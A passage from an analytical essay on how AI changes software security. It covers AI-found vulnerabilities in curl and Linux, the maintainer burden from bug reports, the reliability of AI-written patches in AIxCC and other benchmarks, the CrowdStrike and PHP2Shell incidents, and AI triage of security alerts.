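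These results don't show how much of the improvement came from the model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) counted serious vulnerabilities at 21 organizations and found 142% more in April 2026 than the 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. But spending on the search also rose sharply, because Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits. Older models might have found many of the same flaws if they had been used as heavily. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was much better at writing exploits, but that its advantage in finding flaws probably came mostly from fewer false positives and better judgments of severity.

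Its main counterexample was curl, a program and code library for transferring data, with around thirty billion installations. Mythos Preview's first scan of curl produced four false positives and one real, low-severity flaw. Other AI tools had already searched the code, and Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, saw no evidence that the new model found more advanced problems than they had.

In September, Anthropic's scanning service found a use-after-free bug in curl that could let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. Stenberg called it one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in a long time, though he thought an attack would most likely just crash the program. If the flaw was already there in the spring, the first scan missed it, so that scan's results may not have meant that curl had few flaws left.

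### Who pays for a wrong report?

Maintainers who search their own code for bugs can test the reports and discard the false ones, much as an attacker does. They are much worse off when strangers search the code and send them unfiltered results. Mozilla points out that responding to a report takes far more time and effort than asking a model for a "problem".

curl has kept unusually detailed records of this. It used to run a bug bounty, which paid people for reporting real vulnerabilities. At one count, Stenberg had received 477 reports, about six a month, and confirmed 73 of them, or 15.4%. So the team already read six or seven reports for every real vulnerability before AI-written reports became a serious problem.

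Then invented reports began arriving in large numbers. According to LWN, Stenberg tried requiring people to declare whether they had used AI, banning offenders, and shaming them in public. The declarations worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting AI use, and banned users could open new accounts the next day. The public shaming helped somewhat. In January 2026, curl ended the bounty because of the volume of worthless reports.

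The reports soon improved, but they also became more numerous. By spring, curl was again confirming about 15 or 16% of them, according to daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). In a post that the programmer Willison (2026) quoted in May, Stenberg said that more than one report a day was now arriving, four to five times the 2024 rate. At that rate, the team confirms about one vulnerability a week and has to read about six other reports. In one week in April, it received seven reports and confirmed one, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*.

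The confirmation rate has hardly changed since the bounty's earlier years, but the unconfirmed reports are different. About 43% of reports earlier in 2026 described real bugs that weren't vulnerabilities. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that made-up reports have been almost absent since the spring, and he calls the current mix of high volume and high quality a much harder problem. A maintainer can close a nonsensical report quickly, but has to assess a real bug and usually fix it.

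On November 5, 2026, Anthropic's scanning service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email, and the team confirmed five, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, so 41 of the 45 reports identified real problems. Three of the others were not bugs at all, and one proposed a change that would have introduced the vulnerability it described. curl had recently raised its bar for what counts as a vulnerability, which lowered the number confirmed. In June, a week-long search by a security engineer using OpenAI's models similarly produced 22 issues, one of which the team had confirmed as a vulnerability when Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*, wrote about it.

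Many of the newer reports involve combinations of options that real users are unlikely to try. An attacker can ignore such a result. The curl team can't simply do the same, because if it refuses to register a true vulnerability, the reporter can appeal and someone else may register it. Each registration creates work for security teams around the world.

In July 2026, the curl team stopped taking vulnerability reports for a month. Stenberg (2026) reports in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that no emergency came up and paying customers were unaffected, but he couldn't yet rule out that attackers had gained from the pause. Since October 26, the project has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, so that more people can help with them. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit the flaws before users have a fix.

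Making every report accurate would not solve this problem. False reports first made the work unbearable for curl's maintainers, and later true ones did too. Anderson's Brian had the same problem even though all his bugs were real.

### Do two searchers find the same bugs?

Maintainers have some advantages over an attacker with the same model. They know what the program is meant to do and already have ways to test it. Lohn adds that there are many more defenders than attackers, and that one defender's discovery can quickly protect the rest. Access to the source code is less of an advantage, because anyone can read open-source code and Mythos Preview could also find flaws in closed-source software.

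A fix blocks an attacker only if it removes a flaw that the attacker knows about or would have found. If both sides use similar models, this should happen more often than in Anderson's example. The Linux kernel's security team has seen signs of this overlap. In a passage that Willison (2026) reproduced in April, kernel developer Willy Tarreau wrote that reports had risen from two or three a week to between five and ten a day, and that most were now correct. He added that the team was getting duplicate reports every day, which had never happened before.

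In May, Linux creator Linus Torvalds complained of "enormous duplication" from different people finding the same bugs with the same tools. The project's documentation had begun to warn that several researchers often find the same AI-found bug on the same day, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*. Torvalds concluded that bugs found by AI are practically public already and that handling them on a private list wastes everyone's time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing list almost entirely unmanageable*.

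Neither man gives a percentage, and nobody could estimate one for attackers from duplicate reports, because attackers don't tell the mailing list what they find. Anthropic's method suggests that a single model often finds the same bugs repeatedly, at least the easier ones. Carlini and colleagues gave each agent a different file partly to avoid finding the same bug hundreds of times. In Heelan's second experiment, however, o3 found the known flaw in only one of 100 runs, so another person doing ten runs the same way would have had about a 10% chance of finding it.

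If two people search independently, their overlap gives an estimate of how many bugs exist. Suppose one finds a bugs, the other finds b, and m bugs are on both lists. The second person has found a share m/a of the first person's bugs and, if all bugs are equally easy to find, about the same share of all bugs. So the total is roughly

ab / m

If a maintainer finds 100 bugs, an outsider finds 50, and 10 bugs are on both lists, the estimated total is about 500, of which the two have found 140. If 40 were on both lists, the estimate would be 125.

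The many duplicate reports of kernel bugs can make the total number of bugs look too small, because people who use the same model tend to find and miss the same ones. An attacker with a different model, or a better one, may find flaws that none of them could.

High overlap also has a drawback for maintainers, because it protects users only after they have the fix. If a dozen researchers can find a bug on the same day, an attacker may find it that day too, before anyone has fixed it.

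### Is the supply of bugs running out?

The counterargument to Anderson is that bugs are finite and fixing one removes it for good, so maintainers who search hard enough will eventually leave attackers no bugs to exploit. Mozilla's Bobby Holley said after the Firefox work that the defects were "finite" and that defenders could "finally find them all", according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. Mozilla's engineers wrote soon afterwards that they had not yet found them all.

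The table uses Anderson's own figures to show how much searching it might take. It assumes that AI multiplies Paddy's and Brian's testing hours by the same factor, and lists what each would find in one year, starting with the original million bugs.

| Testing hours compared with Anderson's | Bugs Paddy finds | Share of these that Brian also finds | Bugs only Paddy has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 1 | 1% | 1 |
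| 10 times | 10 | 10% | 9 |
| 100 times | 100 | 63% | 37 |
| 1,000 times | 1,000 | 99.995% | 0.05 |

At first, the extra testing helps Paddy, because he finds more bugs and Brian still misses many of them. Once testing increases more than about a hundredfold, it helps Brian, because he now misses few bugs. Carlini and colleagues predict a similar pattern for real software, in which attackers may have the advantage in the short term and defenders later. They point to fuzzing, which feeds a program random inputs until it crashes. People once feared that fuzzing would help attackers, but it is now a standard defensive tool.

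The table leaves out several things that favor Paddy. If bugs vary in difficulty, as in the earlier example with 500 easy ones, a thousandfold increase still leaves him with about three bugs that Brian hasn't found. Maintainers also have to fix the bugs they find, while programmers keep adding new ones as they write code. If a project adds 40 vulnerabilities a year, and an annual search finds half of those present, the number left after each search settles at 40. A search that finds 90% would leave about four.

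Fixes can also add new bugs or miss related ones. Stenberg writes in *Scrutinize our assessments* that when curl announces a set of fixes, researchers immediately use AI to search them for omissions and similar mistakes. An attacker can do the same and use a fixed bug to find another that nobody has fixed.

*Approaching zero bugs?* (Stenberg, April 2026) proposes a simple way to check whether a project is running out of old flaws. If tools have found nearly all of them, newly found vulnerabilities should be in recent code, so their age should fall toward zero, and the number of bug fixes should also drop. Stenberg saw neither happening yet in curl's data, but warned against drawing conclusions from a single project.

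The following months didn't show a clear decline either. curl fixed nine vulnerabilities in the release after the July pause and 22 in the one on October 14. Only one of the 22 was high-severity, and before that curl had published only two such flaws since 2021. So there may be far fewer serious flaws than minor ones. An attacker usually needs a serious flaw, or several minor ones that work together, so maintainers might prevent most practical attacks long before they fix every bug.

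Maintainers can search new code before releasing it, when it has no users for attackers to target. This advantage doesn't depend on finding all the old bugs. Mozilla plans to have its agents scan each change as it enters the code. If this works, attackers will increasingly have to rely on flaws that the maintainers' tools missed.

For flaws already in released software, who benefits more depends on how fast the fixes arrive. In *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, the security writer Schneier (2026) thinks the technology favors defenders if they can patch their software and get the patches to users quickly. Firefox's effort needed code from more than 100 people. At curl, eleven of the bugs in the November email were still unfixed when Stenberg wrote about them.

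## How reliable must an AI-written patch be?

Fixes reach users sooner if people check them less, but an unchecked fix may be wrong. It can leave the vulnerability open or stop the software from working. A maintainer has to test for both problems, because deleting a feature closes every hole in it but takes the feature away from users, while leaving the code alone breaks nothing but doesn't fix the vulnerability.

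A repair has six steps, and an AI error usually costs much more in the later ones.

| Step | What an AI error costs | Available checks |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the flaw | Time spent on a flaw that may not exist | Running the exploit |
| Write the change | Another try | Compiling the program |
| Show that the flaw is gone | Users think they are safe when they aren't | Replaying the exploit, searching for variants, expert review |
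| Show that nothing else broke | Wrong output, lost features or crashes | Test suites, comparing outputs, expert review |
| Release | Every customer gets the same mistake | A trial on a small group |
| Install | A server goes down, or stays vulnerable without its owner knowing | Monitoring, checking which version is running |

In the first two steps, maintainers can retry almost as freely as attackers can. If the model's exploit doesn't crash the program, or its patch doesn't compile, they ask again. However, an exploit may stop working for reasons unrelated to the patch, such as a broken test setup. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) guards against this by having an AI agent run the exploit on the original program, on the patched program, and once more after removing the patch. The exploit has to work, fail and then work again. According to the agent's own records, all 23 patches in a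 small trial passed. This is evidence that each patch stopped the exploit it was tested against, but a different exploit might still work.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, a US military research agency, held a contest covering the steps before release. In the 2025 final of its AI Cyber Challenge, seven teams' AI systems worked for about six days without human help on real open-source projects in which the organizers had planted 63 vulnerabilities. Together, the systems found 54 and patched 43 (68% of those planted and 80% of those found), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. DARPA also counted 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. In *SoK*, a later study of the contest, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) counted 25, of which the teams patched 12.

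DARPA gave the average cost as about $152 per task. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts any successful submission as a task, including an input that only demonstrates a flaw, so $152 was not the price of a patch. The teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw that at least one team patched. But that figure includes the cost of all the searching for flaws, and several teams often worked on the same flaw.

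A patch earned up to six points and a demonstration of a flaw up to two. Both lost value with time, down to half at the deadline. The organizers then multiplied a team's score on each project by

1 − (1 − r)⁴

where r is the share of its submissions that were accurate. A team that was right 90% of the time lost almost nothing, and one that was right half the time lost only 6%. At 25% accuracy, the loss was 32%. So waiting until the deadline could cost a team far more than being wrong on every second submission. The organizers chose this lenient formula to encourage research while discouraging spam. They didn't even count a patch as inaccurate if it closed the hole but failed the project's functional tests, on the grounds that a real project's own testing would catch it. A hospital that installs patches automatically would need a much harsher formula.

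Even so, the penalty decided second place. Theori was ahead of Trail of Bits before the penalty, but lost 16.3 points and finished third, 8.7 points behind. Second place paid $3 million and third place $1.5 million.

Patch accuracy varied widely between teams. Zhang and colleagues put it at 84% for the winner, Team Atlanta, 79% for Trail of Bits and 32% for Theori. Some of Theori's rejected patches were probably redundant rather than wrong, since the rules counted surplus patches as inaccurate. Shellphish reached 100%, probably in part because it ran many test inputs through each patched program for five minutes before submitting. It also earned less than a third of Team Atlanta's points for patches, although breakdowns in its system were a major reason.

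### Does a patch that passes its tests work?

The simplest check on a patch is to run the original exploit again. CSET, a Georgetown University research center, warns against "patching the exploit", which means blocking one route to a flaw while leaving others open.

People make this mistake too. In 2016, the maintainers of plexus-utils, a Java library, fixed a flaw in how it unpacked archives. A malicious archive could contain a file named "../escape.txt", which the library would write outside the intended folder. The fix checked that the file's full path began with the folder's path. This blocked the reported attack, but "/tmp/x/target_EVIL" also begins with "/tmp/x/target", so an attacker could still write to a neighboring folder whose name started with the intended folder's name. The maintainers closed this gap in 2025 by requiring a slash after the folder's path.

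In *P2Patch*, Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues (2026) use this case to argue that each new patch should itself be attacked. In their system, one AI agent writes an exploit and another patches the program. The first agent then attacks the patched version, and any new exploit joins the list that the final patch must block. They tested the system on 101 known vulnerabilities. In 41% of runs, the patch blocked the first exploit, but the attacking agent then found a different one that worked.

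They then tested the finished patches with attacks that neither agent had seen. Among attacks that the official human fix blocks, the system blocked 84.7%, compared with 78.1% for Claude Code working in a single pass. It also blocked 62.5% of the attacks that got past the official fix, compared with Claude Code's 42.1%. Here the defender uses the attacker's ability to retry easily to check its own patch. But if the attacking agent finds nothing, the patch may still have a hole, for the same reason that ten clean code reviews don't prove a program safe.

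Checking that a patch broke nothing else is harder, because someone has to know what the program was supposed to do. *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the programming language PHP. PHP's range function makes a list of numbers or letters, and certain mixtures of inputs crashed it. An AI tool stopped the crash by making the function refuse anything but text at that point in the code. The patch blocked the exploit and passed all of PHP's existing tests. However, PHP allows such mixtures, and range(9.9, '0') should count down from 9.9 to 0.9. The developers' fix did this, and they added a test for it.

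Yu and colleagues used such tests to check AI patches at scale. They collected 209 vulnerabilities whose developers had written a new test along with the fix, and ran three repair tools with two models each, five times per vulnerability. Of the 2,952 patches that blocked the exploit and passed the existing tests, 1,250 failed the developers' new test. The researchers judged another 172 wrong because those patches merely avoided a check. So about 48% of the patches that looked correct at first were wrong.

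Retrying would not have solved this. For 59 of the 209 flaws, the tools produced patches that passed the ordinary tests, but all of these patches failed the new test, in up to 30 tries. When an imperfect check such as the ordinary tests decides which patches to accept, it limits the success rate that retrying can reach, and for these flaws that limit was zero.

Those models date from 2025, but later ones had similar trouble. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 AI agents 213 flaws and checked each patch with additional crashing inputs, harmless inputs and the project's tests. OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.6 Sol did best, blocking the original exploit in 97% of cases and fully solving 59%. Replaying the exploit caught only 6 of its 87 failures. Raising the budget from $5 to $25 per flaw lifted the agent's success rate by just over two percentage points.

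About half of the Codex patches that stopped the exploit but failed the closer checks were local guards, which add a check near the crash without fixing the mistake that led to it. Other patches changed too much. In nDPI, a network analysis tool, one agent avoided an overflow by deleting the whole block of code that reads details of encrypted connections.

Shen and colleagues chose flaws whose cause lies away from the crash, so agents should do better on ordinary ones. They also disguised the code so that agents couldn't reproduce the published fix from their training data. On an older benchmark without this precaution, about a quarter of the agents' patches closely matched the ones human developers had written. A newly found flaw has no published fix to reproduce, so the lower scores are more relevant to maintainers than the older, higher ones.

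Two smaller studies also had people check AI patches. *CodeMechanic* (2026) reviewed 51 exploit-blocking patches from its own tool. Zhang and colleagues gave the contest's planted flaws to Claude Code and to a simpler agent, MultiRetrieval, both using Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Model use cost $341, and experts spent two person-weeks checking the results.

| Patches | What they had passed | Share that failed closer checks |
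|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, three repair tools | Original exploit and existing tests | 42% of 2,952 |
| Zhang and colleagues, Claude Code | Original exploit and existing tests | 38% of 53 |
| Zhang and colleagues, MultiRetrieval | Original exploit and existing tests | 46% of 57 |
| *CodeMechanic* | Original exploit | 33% of 51 |
| Shen and colleagues, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Original exploit | 39% of 207 |

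The shares are surprisingly close, given the studies' different models, flaws and standards. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* reports worse results on six flaws that needed changes in several places. About 54% of the patches left the flaw open or added a new one, another 20% changed unrelated behavior, and about a quarter were fully correct.

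*SoK* (2025), a survey of automated repair, cites an estimate that 12% of human-written security patches are defective, with 7% failing to fix the vulnerability completely and 5% introducing a new one. If that rate applied to the 423 security bugs Mozilla fixed in April 2026, about 50 of the fixes would be defective. AI patches therefore don't have to be perfect to be as reliable as human ones, but on this evidence, passing an exploit test and the existing test suite isn't enough to make them that reliable.

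### An update that did an attacker's work

On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent its customers new detection rules for its Falcon security software. The rules referred to 21 inputs, but the software supplied only 20. When Falcon tried to read the missing one, it read memory it shouldn't have and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike had a program for checking such updates, but it was built on the same mistaken assumption that there would be 21 inputs, so it let the update through.

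CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that it had affected 8.5 million computers by then. Many crashed each time they started, before they could download a correction, so staff had to repair them by hand.

An attacker who wanted to disable millions of computers would have to get past the defenses on many networks. CrowdStrike's update passed through those defenses because customers had given the company's software deep access to their machines and let it update itself. One error reached every customer at once, which made it a common-mode failure on the defender's side. A faulty AI-written patch sent through the same channel could do similar damage without an attacker.

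Customers could avoid the shared channel by using AI to write their own patches, and Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* predicts that some will. An error would then affect one company instead of thousands. But fewer people would test each patch, and the essay notes that liability for a faulty patch would be unclear.

### Waiting can also be a mistake

While a company tests a patch, its servers remain vulnerable. The same essay argues that defenders have long assumed they would have time to patch after a flaw became known, and that they no longer do. Publishing a patch can speed up an attack, because anyone can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw.

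The available averages support the same conclusion. Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, put the average time to exploitation at 63 days for 2018 and 2019, and at five days for 2023. Software makers took 52 days on average to fix a reported flaw in 2021, according to figures from Google's Project Zero that Shen and colleagues cite. Exploitation and repair times are measured from different starting points, so one should not be subtracted from the other. Still, a company that spent two weeks testing each patch would have been well ahead of the average attacker in 2019 and behind in 2023.

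Attackers can also exploit a flaw before it is patched, as they did with PHP2Shell in October 2026. Security researchers using OpenAI and Google models had found two critical flaws in PHP, which runs about 70% of websites. The flaws could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in, and they became known before the fix was ready. The PHP team scheduled the fix for release at 14:00 UTC on October 21, and administrators around the world prepared to patch at once (Kerner, 2026, *PHP2Shell explained*).

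Amazon later found an October 17 attempt to exploit the flaws in its network of decoy servers (Tsai, 2026, *PHP2Shell*). Several other security companies also saw attempts before the patches came out (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors*). Even an administrator who installed the fix immediately would have done so four days after the first known attempt.

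Some site owners didn't wait for the patch. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, choosing a small, controlled outage over a possible break-in. Others used temporary blocking rules, two of which Tsai reproduces. One turns off a PHP feature that tracks the progress of uploads. The other rejects the type of request that browsers use to send files, which breaks every upload form on a site, but the owner can remove the rule in seconds. Neither rule was an official remedy, and PHP developer Gina Peter Banyard said that "the only mitigation is patching / upgrading PHP".

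*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that mass activity began soon after the release and that many servers were running outdated versions. Yet by October 26, the confirmed successes were on servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, and nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Attackers were trying to break in, but there was no public evidence that they were getting into large numbers of real sites. Some may have got in unnoticed, since an intruder who has installed a backdoor has good reason to avoid attention.

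In *PHP2Shell*, sonic0002 (2026) warns that the version number PHP reports can mislead administrators into thinking a patched server is vulnerable or a vulnerable one is patched. A fully patched server running Ubuntu 24.04 still reports version 8.3.6, although PHP's own fixed release is 8.3.36, so an AI agent that relied on the number would keep trying to patch a safe machine. The opposite mistake is worse, because the agent would mark a vulnerable server as patched.

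The October release didn't end the problem either. Within days, researchers revealed another related bug that could let attackers run code, and PHP didn't issue an emergency patch for it (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug*). phpAfterShell followed in November. This flaw reopened the original attack path if something interrupted PHP while it was overwriting a visitor's session data (Arghire, 2026, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*). Installing the October fix was still the right decision because it removed flaws that attackers were already trying to use.

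### Making a wrong patch cheaper

How reliable a patch must be depends on what happens if it's wrong and what happens if the company waits. Suppose a company can install a patch today or test it for a week first. If the patch is good, installing it today avoids an expected loss B from break-ins during that week. If the patch breaks the servers, it costs C. Let q be the chance that it's good. Installing today is better if qB is greater than (1 − q)C, which means

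q > C / (B + C)

Suppose a break-in would cost $5 million, and installing a bad patch on every server at once would cost $2 million. In a week with a 2% chance of a break-in, B is $100,000, and the patch needs to be about 95% reliable. If attackers are using the flaw and the chance of a break-in is 40%, B rises to $2 million, and reliability of 50% is enough.

The company could also use staged release, which means installing the patch on a few servers first and continuing only if they keep working. If it starts with 1% of its servers and stops there when something breaks, a bad patch costs about $20,000 instead of $2 million.

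| Chance of a break-in during the week | Reliability needed, all servers at once | Reliability needed, 1% of servers first |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 95% | 17% |
| 40% | 50% | 1% |

These figures are invented, and the lowest ones make sense only if the trial reveals every bad patch and takes hours rather than days. But they show why a company might reasonably install an AI-written patch in stages, even if it would never send that patch to every machine at once. After the outage, CrowdStrike said it would release such rule files in stages. If it had first sent the July file to 1% of the computers it eventually reached, about 85,000 would have crashed.

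Rollback, which returns a machine to its previous version, lowers C further by shortening the outage. It works only if the machine can still receive instructions, and many CrowdStrike customers had machines that could not. It also restores the software but not necessarily the data. If a patch writes wrong values into a hospital's records for a week before anyone notices, rolling it back does not correct them.

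Staging leaves the last servers in line vulnerable longest, and attackers can study the patch as soon as the first group has it. A temporary blocking rule that stops most attacks for a few days lowers the chance of a break-in while the company tests, so the company can be stricter about the patch. In the example, a rule that cut the 40% chance to 4% would raise the reliability needed for immediate installation on all servers from 50% to 91%. The rule can be crude and AI-written, provided that somebody notices when it blocks legitimate users and can turn it off.

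None of this helps much with a patch that leaves the vulnerability in place. Such a patch causes no crashes, so it passes the trial on the first 1% of servers and then goes to all the rest. The 2016 plexus-utils fix would have passed any staged release, and it went uncorrected for nine years. A company can be fairly relaxed about whether an AI-written patch might break something if it can see the breakage and undo it. But to find out whether the patch fixes the vulnerability, it has to attack the patched program or have someone who understands the vulnerability read the change.

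## How accurate must AI be to watch a network?

Some vulnerabilities stay open for months and others have no patch yet, so defenders also need to notice when somebody gets in. The security operations center (SOC) does this work. Sensors on laptops, servers and network equipment record events such as logins, downloads and programs starting. Detection software compares these events with rules, or with normal behavior, and raises an alert when something looks wrong. Analysts sort the alerts, a step called triage, and close those that seem harmless. They investigate the rest by searching the logs for related events, such as a suspicious account's logins to other machines. If they find an intruder, they contain the damage by disconnecting machines, blocking accounts and changing passwords.

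AI can make mistakes at any of these steps. The early ones are especially difficult because almost everything the software looks at is harmless.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a company's systems produce 100,000 events a day, ten of them malicious. Its detector catches 99% of malicious events and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Each day it raises about 10 real alarms and 1,000 false ones, so only about 1% of its alarms are real, even though it classifies 99% of events correctly.

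Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, illustrated the problem using a medical test that is 99% accurate, for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the healthy people who wrongly test positive far outnumber the people who are ill. The company is in the same position, since ten events in 100,000 is also one in 10,000.

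In general, suppose a share m of events is malicious, and the detector flags a share d of the malicious events and a share f of the harmless ones. The share of alarms that are real is

md / (md + f(1 − m))

This is Iyengar's formula for an imperfect verifier, with malicious events in place of correct answers. A 1% error rate did fairly little harm when 5% of the answers were correct, but it does severe harm when only 0.01% of events are malicious.

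| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real, 99% detection | Share that are real, 50% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 1% | 0.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 9% | 5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 50% | 33% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 91% | 83% |

For half the alarms to be real, the detector can wrongly flag only about one in 10,000 harmless events. Doubling the detection rate helps much less than cutting the false-alarm rate tenfold, which is why Axelsson called false alarms the limiting factor.

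Axelsson's example was a small office with 100,000 events and only two intrusions a day. Even a detector that caught both would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. In published tests, every detector that looked for unusual behavior had a false-positive rate at least ten times too high. A few others came close to the target. But in a large DARPA test of detectors that recognized known attacks, detection rates fell sharply when the attacks were new.

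Nobody had yet measured how many false alarms a security analyst would tolerate, so Axelsson turned to research on control rooms in places such as power stations and paper mills. That research suggested that most operators stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. He also cited advice from 1948 that burglars should tackle an alarm system during working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms.

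Analysts today seem to know the problem well. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) cites a 2022 study of their views titled "99% false positives". The study was qualitative, so the 99% figure is not a measured industry average.

False alarms and costs both grow with the size of the network. Microsoft says it processes more than 100 trillion security signals a day. If each one needed a separate decision, a false-positive rate of one in a billion would still produce 100,000 false alarms daily. Having a language model read every signal at a thousandth of a cent each would cost a billion dollars a day. A defender at this scale has to use cheaper software to raise alerts and have the expensive model read only those. Withers expects these costs to favor attackers if the best AI keeps getting more expensive to run, because an attacker can spend on one part of a network while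 the defender has to cover all of it.

AI can also help before any alert exists by writing detection rules, a task that Microsoft's CTI-REALM benchmark tests. A company can run a draft rule on last month's logs, count the false alarms and ask the AI for a better version, so it can retry almost as freely as an attacker with a private test server. But old logs are a poor test of whether a rule catches attacks that nobody noticed at the time.

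### Letting AI close alerts

After detectors raise alerts, a language model can read each one in context and judge whether it is real. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tested this on two sets of alerts. In the first, GPT-5 correctly classified 48 of 50 real alerts and all 50 false ones, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly classified all 50 real alerts and 46 of the false ones. In the second, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly classified four of five real alerts and 27 of 30 false ones.

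These are good results on small samples. A model that misjudges 6% of false alerts would still judge 50 in a row correctly about one time in 20, and a company can infer almost nothing from one miss in five about how many attacks the model would miss in a year. Also, half of the alerts in the first set were real, a far larger share than most SOCs can expect.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) used a harder test, with two-day runs that included legitimate surprises a detector can flag as suspicious, such as a new service, a reorganization and a holiday. For each alert, the model received up to 25 of the events behind it, along with details such as a person's role and usual working hours. It closed about 90% of the false alerts, cutting them from 32.7 a day to about three.

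But for 59 of the alerts, the model had been given at least one event from an attack, and it closed between 21 and 31 of those as well. One attack can set off several alerts, so closing one doesn't always hide the attack. Even so, of the 39 attacks that the detectors had found, between 12 and 17 had no alert left for an analyst to see. The share of all attacks that reached the analysts fell from 53% to between 30% and 37%.

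A filter that hides a third or more of the detected attacks can still be useful if analysts don't have time to read every alarm. Suppose it performed equally well on the company's 1,010 daily alarms. It would cut the 1,000 false alarms to 100 and the ten true ones to five or six. Two analysts who spend ten minutes on each alarm can read about 100 a day between them. If they picked alarms at random without the AI, they would see about one of the ten true ones, compared with five or six with it.

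If the company had about twenty analysts, enough to read every alert, the same filter would cause them to miss four or five true alerts a day. So a filter is worth having when it keeps a larger share of the true alerts than the staff would have time to read without it. Analysts in an overloaded SOC leave many alerts unread, so even a rather poor filter can be a big improvement there.

The company can also let the AI rank alerts without closing any. The analysts would start at the top of the list and see roughly the same alerts, but the rest would stay open. If a second alert came in about a machine, an analyst could go back to the first.

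If the AI closes alerts, the company needs to learn how many of them were real attacks. In the example, it closes about 900 false alerts and four true ones a day. Staff who reread 50 of these at random each day would find a true one every four or five days on average. That is too slow to stop most intruders, but after a few months it would give a rough estimate of the miss rate. Harmless imitation attacks would give an estimate sooner, at least for the kinds of attack the company thought to imitate.

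### Can AI investigate the alerts that remain?

Investigation takes longer than triage and depends more on piecing together evidence. *CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025) tested two parts of the work. The first part had 609 multiple-choice questions about logs of what malicious programs did in an isolated copy of Windows, and the models answered between 23% and 34% correctly. The second part asked about published reports on attackers and their methods. The models scored between 43% and 53% when they read the reports as images, and five to ten points higher when they had the text.

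The scoring was strict. A question could have up to ten options, and the model had to pick every right one and no wrong ones. With ten options there are 1,023 possible selections, so the models did far better than chance. A model that spotted three of four signs of ransomware would score zero on that question, although an analyst would probably still find its answer useful. Models that reason at length gained less here than they do in mathematics and programming, which is harder to attribute to the scoring.

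The logs are also very long. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025) reports that the full prompts run up to 128,000 tokens (word fragments). It leaves out this part of the benchmark because its models were trained on at most 8,000 tokens at a time. Small models like these are the ones a company could most easily afford to run on every alert.

Wu, Velazco and colleagues (2025) came closer to a real investigation in *ExCyTIn-Bench*. They took eight attacks that had happened elsewhere and re-enacted them on the systems of Alpine Ski House, a fictional company used to demonstrate security products. The records filled 57 database tables. An AI agent starts from one alert and must write its own database queries to find a particular fact, such as the identifier of an account the attacker used. It gets one point for the right answer and part of a point for reaching a clue along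 the way.

GPT-4o averaged 0.293 over 589 questions, and Claude Opus 4.5, the best model, averaged 0.606. These scores include partial credit, so Claude Opus 4.5 answered at most 61% of the questions correctly. The two models date from 2024 and 2025, and the improvement between them suggests current models would do better.

The agents relied heavily on earlier detection. In a separate test, GPT-4o's average score fell from 0.260 to 0.213 when it had only the raw logs, and rose to 0.459 when it had only the alert records. Part of that gain came from the questions, which Wu and colleagues built to start and end at alerts. Still, the agent's job is hardest when an intruder sets off no alerts.

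GPT-4o's average score rose from 0.354 to 0.563 when it was given up to three tries per question and only the best one counted. But picking the best try required the answer key, which a SOC doesn't have. An analyst can partly make up for this by checking the agent's evidence. If the agent reports that an intruder used a certain account, it can point to the login record, which the analyst can check in a minute. But if it reports no sign of an intruder, it has no record to point to, so the analyst can't check the finding this way.

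An AI agent can work out what an intruder did and still plan a poor response. *SecRespond* (2026) scores agents separately on detection and on planning a response. In one group of tests, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 100 for detection and 33.5 for planning. Its two predecessors also scored 100 for detection, but 16.5 and 50 for planning, so planning scores in that group did not rise steadily with newer models.

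Staff at CrowdStrike and Microsoft, which both sell security software, helped write *CyberSOCEval* and *ExCyTIn-Bench* respectively. The low scores don't promote AI analysts, so they are easier to believe than a vendor's praise for its own product. But neither benchmark measures how much AI helps a person. Deason and colleagues cite a 2024 laboratory study by Oniagbi, which found that AI assistance made the first sorting of alerts much faster and less tiring for analysts, and that it worked best when a person stayed in charge.

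### What does each mistake cost?

The damage from a missed intrusion can range from nothing to the loss of the whole business, depending on what the intruder does next. Companies also take longest to discover this kind of mistake.

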